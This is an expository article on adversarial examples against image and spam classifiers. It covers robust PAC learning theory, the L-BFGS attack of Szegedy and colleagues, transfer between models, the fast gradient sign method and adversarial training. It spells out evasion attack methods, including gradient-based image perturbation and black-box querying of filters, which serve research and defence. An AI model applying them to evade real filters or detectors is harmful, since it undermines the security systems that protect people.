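# Adversarial examples at test time: the fast gradient sign attack and what learning theory can guarantee against it

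## Test-time attacks and what a guarantee against them would say

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a trained classifier get it wrong. The standard examples are photographs. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* shows a picture that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005 is added, the picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The more famous panda image of 2014 works the same way.

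According to Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), researchers have studied attacks on trained models for more than twenty years, but the subject drew wide attention only after two papers on image classifiers, from 2013 and 2014. Since then, people have used similar methods to fool road-sign classifiers, face recognition and speech recognition. They have also proposed many defences, but stronger attacks soon broke many of them. This record is the main reason for wanting theorems. A defence that withstands every known attack may fail against a new one, whereas a proof that covers all permitted alterations also covers those nobody has thought of, provided that its assumptions hold for the classifier.

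### What an attacker computes

A classifier takes an input x, a list of D numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a label. In a neural network, the label depends on many adjustable numbers, the weights θ. A loss function, loss(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network's output on x fits the correct label y. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct label with high confidence, and it grows as confidence moves to wrong labels. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on n labelled examples small. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Each training step uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

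Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare training with an attack in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Training holds the examples fixed and minimizes the loss over θ, while the attacker holds θ fixed and maximizes the loss over the input, within some limit on how far the input may move. The attacker uses the slopes of the loss, as training does, but takes them with respect to the input, one per pixel.

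A model with one weight w and one input number x shows the difference between a training step and an attack. Let its score be wx, with a positive score meaning the label +1, and let the loss be the commonly used ln(1 + e^(−ywx)), where y is the correct label. At w = 2, x = 0.5 and y = +1, the loss is 0.313. The slope in w is −0.134, so a training step raises w to reduce the loss. The slope in x is −0.538, so an attacker lowers x to increase it. At x = 0.4 the loss rises to 0.371, but the model still predicts the correct label because the score, 0.8, is positive. A small change to one coordinate has little effect, but an attacker can change thousands of coordinates in an image.

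The attacker needs the model's weights to compute these slopes directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs.

The same taxonomy separates attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack the adversary interferes with training, for instance by inserting false examples into the data. In an evasion attack the adversary changes only the inputs to the trained model. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks, and the theory treats them separately from poisoning. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) assumes an uncorrupted training sample and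 an adversary who appears only at test time, and later work has largely kept its definitions.

### Perturbation sets and robust error

The theory specifies what the adversary may do through a perturbation set U(x), which contains every altered version of the input x that the adversary is allowed to present. Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) is not empty, but in practice researchers mostly use all points within a distance ε of x. Two common measures of distance are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 grey image by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.1 and the ℓ2 size is 2.8. If the attacker instead shifts one pixel by 1 and leaves the rest alone, both sizes are 1. The two norms therefore disagree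 about which change is larger.

Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees is barely noticeable but can change many pixels a great deal, and Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the natural alterations that these distance limits miss. Mądry and Kolter call the choice of which changes to allow "an important question (that we put aside)". Most of the theorems also take the perturbation set U as given, and a proof for one set guarantees nothing about attacks outside it.

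Suppose now that examples (x, y) come from a probability distribution P. The ordinary error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

err(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ].

The robust error is the probability that some permitted alteration makes it fail:

R_U(h) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. When U(x) contains only x, robust error equals ordinary error. An example counts as an error if some z in U(x) is misclassified, whether or not anyone could find that z. The formula therefore doesn't depend on gradients or on what the attacker knows, and a bound on robust error holds against white-box and black-box attackers alike. The formula assumes that every z in U(x) should have the same label as x, which is reasonable for tiny changes but fails once ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

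Take inputs that are single numbers, ε = 0.1, and a threshold classifier that answers "+" at 0.5 and above and "−" below. Five test points give this count:

| Input x | Correct label | Answer at x | U(x) | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | − | − | 0.10 to 0.30 | no | no |
| 0.42 | − | − | 0.32 to 0.52 | no | yes |
| 0.53 | + | + | 0.43 to 0.63 | no | yes |
| 0.70 | − | + | 0.60 to 0.80 | yes | yes |
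| 0.95 | + | + | 0.85 to 1.05 | no | no |

The ordinary error on these points is 1 in 5 and the robust error is 3 in 5. The points at 0.42 and 0.53 are classified correctly without perturbation, but an adversary can push either of them across the threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.83 leaves one ordinary error, now at 0.53, and cuts the number of robust errors from three to one. No classifier could cut it to zero, because the perturbation sets of 0.42 and 0.53 overlap between 0.43 and 0.52, and any label given there is an error for one of the two points.

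### What ordinary learning theory promises

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the usual framework for getting from a count on five points to a claim about future inputs. It starts from a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers that a learner is compared with, such as all thresholds on the line or all neural networks of one architecture. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from the unknown distribution P. H is PAC learnable if there is a learning rule that, for any α and δ above zero and given enough examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier whose error is within α of the best in H. The number of examples needed may depend on α and δ but not on P. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains why both allowances are unavoidable. δ allows for the chance that a random sample is very unrepresentative,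 and α allows for the fine details of P that even a good finite sample misses.

The simplest learning rule is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks from H a classifier with the fewest errors on the training sample. Suppose H is finite and some member has zero error. A member whose error is above α gets a random example right with probability below 1 − α, so it gets all n right with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−αn). There are at most |H| such members, so the chance that any of them makes no errors on the sample is at most |H|e^(−αn). This bound falls to δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/α. With a thousand classifiers, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 examples give ERM at least a 99% chance of picking a classifier whose error is at most 5%.

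There are infinitely many thresholds on the line, so this count is useless for them. The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces it. It is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b no threshold labels a "+" and b "−", so d = 1. Straight lines in the plane, with "+" on one side and "−" on the other, have d = 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. If one of the four lies in the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other.

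A class H is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and ERM then learns it. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/α in the realizable setting, where some member of H makes no errors. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and α² replaces α in the bound.

### Why this does not cover attacked inputs

Each step of the proof for finite classes used probabilities under P, and its conclusion is about the next example drawn from P, but an attacker does not draw from P. Suppose that inputs are always exactly 0, with label "−", or exactly 1, with label "+", and that a classifier is correct at both but wrong at 0.05 and 0.95. Its ordinary error is zero, but its robust error for ε = 0.1 is 100%. Neither more data from P nor a held-out test set would reveal the fault, because P never produces the inputs at which the classifier fails.

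Real images are less extreme, but Mądry and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of ordinary networks is unsurprising for much the same reason. Standard training minimizes average loss over the data distribution, and that objective does not account for an adversary. In the experiments they cite, adding random noise to test images rarely caused mistakes, while changes along the gradient caused many.

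Adding attacked inputs to the distribution does not make the ordinary theorems apply to them, because the attacker chooses z after seeing x and with a particular classifier in mind. The harmful inputs change with the classifier, so there is no fixed distribution of attacked inputs to sample from. Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning cannot in general be rewritten as ordinary supervised learning with a modified class or a modified loss.

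So the definitions have to change. Robust PAC learning keeps the honest sample from P and replaces the ordinary error with R_U(h) throughout. The counterpart of ERM is the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which returns a member of H that minimizes

(1/n) × (number of training examples (x, y) with h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)).

If the five points above were a training sample, ERM could return a threshold of 0.5 or 0.83, since each makes one ordinary error. RERM would have to return a threshold above 0.80 and no higher than 0.85.

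For finite classes, the earlier proof carries over without change. A classifier whose robust error is above α makes no robust mistake on n examples with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, so 231 examples are again enough for a thousand classifiers. For infinite classes, robust learning differs from ordinary learning because it can require an improper learner. A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper one may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. A vote among three straight lines, for instance, usually has a bent boundary that no single line could have. In ordinary learning, proper learners can learn every learnable class, but Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

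The realizable assumption also becomes stronger, because it now requires a member of H with zero robust error. The overlap between 0.42 and 0.53 shows how easily that fails. Two inputs with different labels whose perturbation sets meet are enough, if P produces both with positive probability. The agnostic version avoids the assumption, but it only guarantees a robust error within α of the best in H, and the best may be poor. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) cites a 2020 benchmark in which the highest robust accuracy was about 66% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and about 38% on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Those figures are for trained networks, and better weights may exist for the same architectures. But if the best network in H were wrong on a third of attacked images, a learner that did no better would satisfy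 an agnostic guarantee.

Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked versions of its training inputs, regenerated during training. But RERM counts an error whenever any harmful z exists, while adversarial training uses only the z that its attack finds. Adversarial training also lowers a smooth loss by gradient steps, which may not reach the best weights in H. A theorem about RERM therefore describes an idealized procedure, and how far it applies to a given network depends on how good the attack and the optimization were.

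### Three kinds of promise

Robust PAC learning guarantees low robust error on average over fresh examples, but it does not identify the inputs on which the classifier can be fooled. The definition of R_U also assumes that the example (x, y) is drawn at random from P and that the adversary controls only the change from x to z. An attacker who can try a thousand photographs and submit the most fragile one has more power than this. A robust error of 5% may then be little protection, because the attacker needs only one photograph from that 5%.

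A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change up to a stated size can alter the prediction. With the threshold at 0.5, the input 0.70 has a certificate of size 0.20, since no change up to that size can take it below 0.5. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, and here it is wrong, because the table gives the correct label as "−". A certificate needs no assumption about P, and it holds even if the attacker chose the starting input. Using certificates to bound robust accuracy requires labelled test data. The share of test points that are both correctly classified and certified at size ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy over the test points. In the table only 0.20 and 0.95 qualify at ε = 0.1, and here the bound of 2 in 5 is exact. For neural networks the bound is usually not exact, because a proof method may fail on an input that is in fact safe. Hanneke and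 Shaeiri also write that provable defences have struggled to scale to large networks and data sets the size of ImageNet.

It is also possible to guarantee low error if the classifier may refuse to label some inputs. Montasser includes a result of this kind for arbitrary test inputs, with no perturbation set to limit the adversary. In exchange, the learner must see the test inputs as a batch before it labels any of them. Such a guarantee has to bound both the error rate on the adversary's inputs and the refusal rate on honest inputs from P, since a classifier that refuses everything never makes a mistake. It does not limit refusals on the adversary's inputs, so an attacker may still be able to force the system to give no answer. This may do little harm in a spam filter that can pass doubtful mail to a person, but it may be dangerous in a car approaching a junction.

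## The first adversarial images, 2013

Spam filters were the first targets of test-time attacks, about ten years before anyone fooled a deep network with a photograph. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) attacked a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word a weight that is high if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its words' weights add up to more than a threshold. Tested on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, it let 94 of the spam messages through. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail, all 481 got through. A filter designed against this particular spammer missed only 93, but designing it required knowing which changes the spammer could make and what they cost.

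That spammer also knew the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. They proved that, against a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, such an attacker can disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features. They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In the remaining runs, the median disguise took between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list.

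Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, worked on the defence. Their adversary may set up to k features of each input to zero. In a linear classifier with weights w and labels y = ±1, feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the score in favour of the correct label, so the worst deletion removes the k largest contributions. If s is their sum, the worst-case loss on the example is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s).

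A standard solver can minimize the sum of these losses exactly. U(x) contains the versions of x with k features deleted, and training uses the one with the highest loss. Nobody has a comparably efficient way to find that version for a deep network.

Many researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to be safer than linear ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two participants, cites a team that attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of them, but that attack was suited to linear classifiers. The reply, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues), a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, describes an attack that follows the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the input, step by step, and returns to the permitted distance whenever a step goes too far. In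 its tests on PDF files, the features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Small neural networks were harder to evade, but only because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. The attack worked much better on them when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones.

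In the same experiments, an attacker who couldn't see the detector trained a substitute on 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli call this the first demonstration that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, in this case between models of the same type trained on different data. They also credit the paper with the first adversarial examples for nonlinear classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. The paper does include an example of a 3 being turned into a 7, but the digit classifier under attack is linear.

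### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), which introduced the name "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what a network had learned, not to study security, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or the background, but the altered images looked the same as the originals.

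Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x with D pixel values between 0 and 1, and let l be a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The problem is to find the change r that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^D.

The second constraint keeps the result a valid image. The first is awkward because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

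minimize c|r| + loss(θ, x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^D.

The loss is now measured against the wrong label l, so the attacker lowers it. The number c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized.

A one-pixel example shows what c does. Let x = 0.5 and let the score be 4x − 1.2, so that the label is "+" above 0.3 and "−" below it. The attacker wants "−", for which the loss is ln(1 + e^(4x − 1.2)), and the shortest step that works is just over 0.2. With c = 1, the penalty problem gives a step of 0.475, more than twice as long as necessary. Raising c to 1.9 shortens the step to 0.225, which still works, but c = 2.2 gives a step of 0.15, too short to change the label. The attacker should therefore search for the largest c that produces the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c. This looks like a slip, since a smaller c means a larger change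 in their formula.

For each value of c, they solved the penalty problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. This descent method uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The "box" keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the method would find the smallest change exactly. A network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation. Any change the attack finds does fool the network, but a smaller one may exist, so the distances in the paper can overstate a network's robustness but cannot understate it.

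### Photographs and digits

The best-known images in the paper come from attacks on AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues randomly picked photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, and changed each so that the network classified it as an ostrich. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by √D. The average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. They also altered images of cars so that a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights failed to recognize them. The attack succeeded on every image for every network they tried.

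Szegedy and colleagues measured how much distortion it took to bring a classifier's accuracy on its MNIST training images down to 0%. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a 1.64% error rate on ordinary test images, the average distortion was 0.058. For linear classifiers, it ranged from 0.062 to 0.14. Good test accuracy was clearly no sign of robustness. The most resistant linear classifier was also by far the least accurate, with a test error of 20%, because it had been trained with an extreme penalty on large weights.

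However, an average distance is not a robust error, because an average of 0.058 does not determine how many digits the model would misclassify after a change of 0.03. Biggio and Roli make the related criticism that the smallest successful change is useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but a real attacker would use the whole permitted change to make the model confidently wrong. They recommend plotting accuracy against attack size, which amounts to estimating robust accuracy for a range of ε.

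Random noise did far less damage. In one comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, which distorted them about sixteen times as much as the adversarial changes did. People could hardly read the noisy digits, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial versions.

### Transfer between models

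Szegedy and colleagues then tested each MNIST model on the examples made for the others. The table shows the errors of the three models that made almost no mistakes on the unaltered images: a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, which is a network that learns features by reconstructing its input.

| Examples made for | Average distortion | Error, 100-unit network | Error, 200-unit network | Error, autoencoder |
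|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear classifier, weak weight penalty | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier, medium penalty | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear classifier, extreme penalty | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
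| Nothing (random noise) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The paper calls the fraction that transfers "relatively large", which is true of only some pairs of models. The examples with the most distortion transfer at the highest rates, so the size of the distortion explains part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks, while examples with a distortion of 0.065 made for one network fooled the other 20.3% of the time. The results for the linear classifiers, which the table leaves out as targets, need more careful interpretation. The classifier with the extreme penalty got 22.7% of one set of transferred examples wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the clean images wrong. The weakly penalized classifier provides better evidence of transfer, since its error rose from 6.7% to 38.2% on examples made for the 200-unit network.

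These models had all learned from the same images, so they may have shared the peculiarities of one training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Both networks made about 2% errors on clean test images. Adversarial test images made for the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 8.2%. These effects are modest, but the attack stops just past the first network's decision boundary, so an example fails if the other network's boundary lies slightly further away. When they enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that size left the error below 3%. Keeping the training data secret would therefore not have protected these networks from an attacker who could collect similar data.

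### How far a small change can grow

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change could have such a large effect on the output. They bounded the amount by which each layer can stretch a change. For layer k, with its input written as u, this bound is a number L_k such that

‖φ_k(u + r) − φ_k(u)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖ for all u and r,

where φ_k is the function that the layer computes. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero, L_k is at most the largest singular value of the matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. A change passes through the layers in turn, so the product of all the L_k bounds the whole network. For AlexNet the bounds ran from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product over its eight layers is about 790,000.

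If the product, L, were small, it would guarantee that small changes to an image can't alter the network's prediction. When the score for the predicted label leads every other score by m, no change with an ℓ2 norm below m/(√2·L) can alter the prediction. With L = 790,000 and a lead of 10, that covers only changes with a norm up to 0.000009, far less than one grey level in a single pixel, so the bound is valid but guarantees almost nothing for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, and suggest penalizing the bounds during training to keep them small.

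The statistician Cosma Shalizi was unconvinced by this explanation. In slides for a 2014 reading group, published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2019), he objects that such a constant measures the worst stretching anywhere in the input space, whereas adversarial examples occur near real images. The product is also pessimistic, because the network reaches it only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

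### Pockets, and a first attempt at a defence

Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. On this view, the many nonlinear layers of a deep network leave blind spots close to almost every image. The noise experiments fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a large region of errors that lies in one particular direction from the image, because noise would miss that too. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ typically moves an image only about σ along any given direction, while an adversarial change of the same root-mean-square size can lie entirely along that direction and go √D times as far, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit. Transfer is harder to reconcile with small pockets, since two networks trained on different images would need to have them in the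 same places. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) rejects the pockets explanation and attributes transfer to the networks' largely linear behaviour.

If the blind spots come from gaps in the training data, adding adversarial examples to the data might fill them. Biggio and colleagues had mentioned this as a possible defence, and Szegedy and colleagues tried it on MNIST. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced some of them with new ones made against the current network. The test error of a 100-unit network fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs and trained the layers above on them.

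Those figures are ordinary test errors, so they show only that the extra examples helped the network on clean digits. They don't show whether a new attack on the retrained network would have been any harder. Shalizi raised this doubt in 2014, asking whether the procedure merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

The method required too much computation for anyone to pursue the question far. Goodfellow and colleagues write that it was impractical at the time because it put a computationally demanding constrained optimization inside the training loop. If L-BFGS takes 20 steps for each of 10 values of c, one adversarial example requires at least 200 gradient computations, while an ordinary training example requires one. The examples also become outdated as the network learns, so they have to be generated again.

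## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

In December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published an attack that needs one gradient per image, while the L-BFGS attack needed hundreds. They derived it from the simplest kind of classifier, a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear model, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the cause was the networks' high nonlinearity.

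### The worst small change to a linear score

Let the score be w·x + b, where w is a list of D weights and b is a constant, and let a positive score mean the label "+". A change r to the input changes the score by

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_D r_D.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each coordinate by at most ε, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. Each coordinate contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose each change without regard to the others. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative:

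r = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

For an image with D = 784 pixels, weights that all have size 0.05, and ε = 0.25, the attack shifts the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. If the model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a score of 5 means 99.3% confidence in "+". The attack lowers it to −4.8, which means 99.2% confidence in "−". Random noise that moves each pixel by +0.25 or −0.25 has the same ℓ∞ size, but its 784 contributions of ±0.0125 mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, and the model stays about 99% confident in "+". The ratio of the two shifts is again √D = 28, which grows with the number of pixels.

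Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A linear score still responds to changes below that precision, and with enough pixels they can add up to a large change in the score.

### One gradient for a network

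A network's loss is not a linear function of the input, but close to x a linear function approximates it:

loss(θ, x + r, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + r·∇ₓloss(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓloss is the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient now stands where w stood before, so the worst change under the approximation is

r = ε·sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires one pass of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network. If the ℓ2 norm is limited instead, the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, ε∇ₓloss/‖∇ₓloss‖₂.

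The attack finds the true worst case only if the linear approximation holds all the way to the edge of the permitted region. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold fairly well, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Designers also try to keep S-shaped sigmoid units on the nearly straight middle of their curve. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss of standard ReLU networks becomes locally convex in the input during training, meaning that it curves upwards. Where it does, an FGSM step raises the loss by at least as much as the linear approximation predicts.

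The best-known demonstration is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. That is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. The systematic tests used smaller images:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
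| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |

The logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered 3s and 7s.

A change of 0.25 to every pixel of a digit is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a change this large by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily. The change also has a root-mean-square size of 0.25, more than four times the average distortion of 0.058 that L-BFGS needed to fool a small MNIST network. FGSM saves computation by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed instead of searching for the smallest change that works.

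When FGSM fools a model on an image, that image's perturbation set contains an input the model misclassifies, so the error under FGSM is a lower bound on robust error at that ε. A network's robust error may be higher, since a better attack could succeed where FGSM's single step failed. For logistic regression, the linear approximation finds the worst perturbation, so the bound is exact and the robust error on those images is 99%.

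### Adversarial logistic regression

With a linear model it is also possible to train against the worst case directly. Write softplus(z) for ln(1 + e^z) and let the label y be +1 or −1. The ordinary logistic loss on an example is

softplus(−y(w·x + b)).

The attacker wants to lower y(w·x + b), so the worst change is r = −yε·sign(w). Substituting it gives

y(w·(x + r) + b) = y(w·x + b) − y²ε‖w‖₁ = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

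since y² = 1. The worst-case loss is therefore

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The paper prints this as softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct for y = +1 but gives ε‖w‖₁ the wrong sign for y = −1. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 9.8 and a negative example has a score of −5. The ordinary loss is 0.0067 and the worst-case loss is 4.81, but the printed formula gives about 0.0000004, as though the attack had helped the classifier. The error seems to come from the remark just before the formula that the gradient's sign is −sign(w), which is also true only for positive examples.

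The corrected loss is convex in w and b, so a standard solver can minimize it over a training sample. Globerson and Roweis had earlier obtained a convex problem for deleted features.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the adversarial term is inside the softplus, so it adds little to the loss once the model is confidently right. When ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.693 to 1.313 for an example on the decision boundary, where the score is 0. If the score favours the correct label by 10, the attack raises the loss only from 0.00005 to 0.00012. Weight decay adds the same amount in both cases. If the model can't make confident predictions, the adversarial term keeps adding a large amount to the loss and makes the poor fit worse.

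With more than two classes, weight decay overstates the danger further, because it penalizes each class's weights as though an attacker could perturb each class's score separately. A single change to the image usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. In a maxout network on MNIST, even a decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve it. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results on the same task.

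### Training networks on the attack

FGSM needs only one extra gradient per example, so it is practical to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed from the current weights each time. This reduced the error on clean MNIST test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors in 10,000 images.

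They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. When they trained it adversarially and used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop, four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. The average of 0.782% was the best reported for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

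Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, they also attacked the retrained model. Its error under FGSM was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model without adversarial training, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. FGSM examples made for the ordinary network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the retrained network itself. Both kinds of example lie within the same ε, so the robust error was at least 19.6%, and a single gradient step evidently missed some harmful changes. Later attacks that took many small steps fooled such networks far more often than these figures suggest.

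Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples gave little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on noisy images in two control experiments. The error under FGSM was still 86.2% when they randomly added +ε or −ε to each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew each change uniformly between −ε and ε. The calculation for the linear score predicts this failure, because random noise almost never produces a hard example and often makes an example easier.

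The experiments also contradicted the 2013 finding that attacks on hidden layers give the best training signal. That result came from a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. In networks with unbounded units, the outputs could grow so large that a fixed change to them no longer mattered. Perturbing only the input usually worked better for these networks.

### Other models, and why attacks transfer

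If excessive linearity causes adversarial examples, a model that is far from linear should behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a high score only near certain learned centres and a low score everywhere else. At ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks resistant because of this low confidence. They are not resistant as measured by robust error, which counts every misclassified digit regardless of confidence. The low confidence would still be useful in a system that can decline to answer. Attempts to build deeper networks with the same property failed, because every version that had enough of this property to resist the attack also had a high training error.

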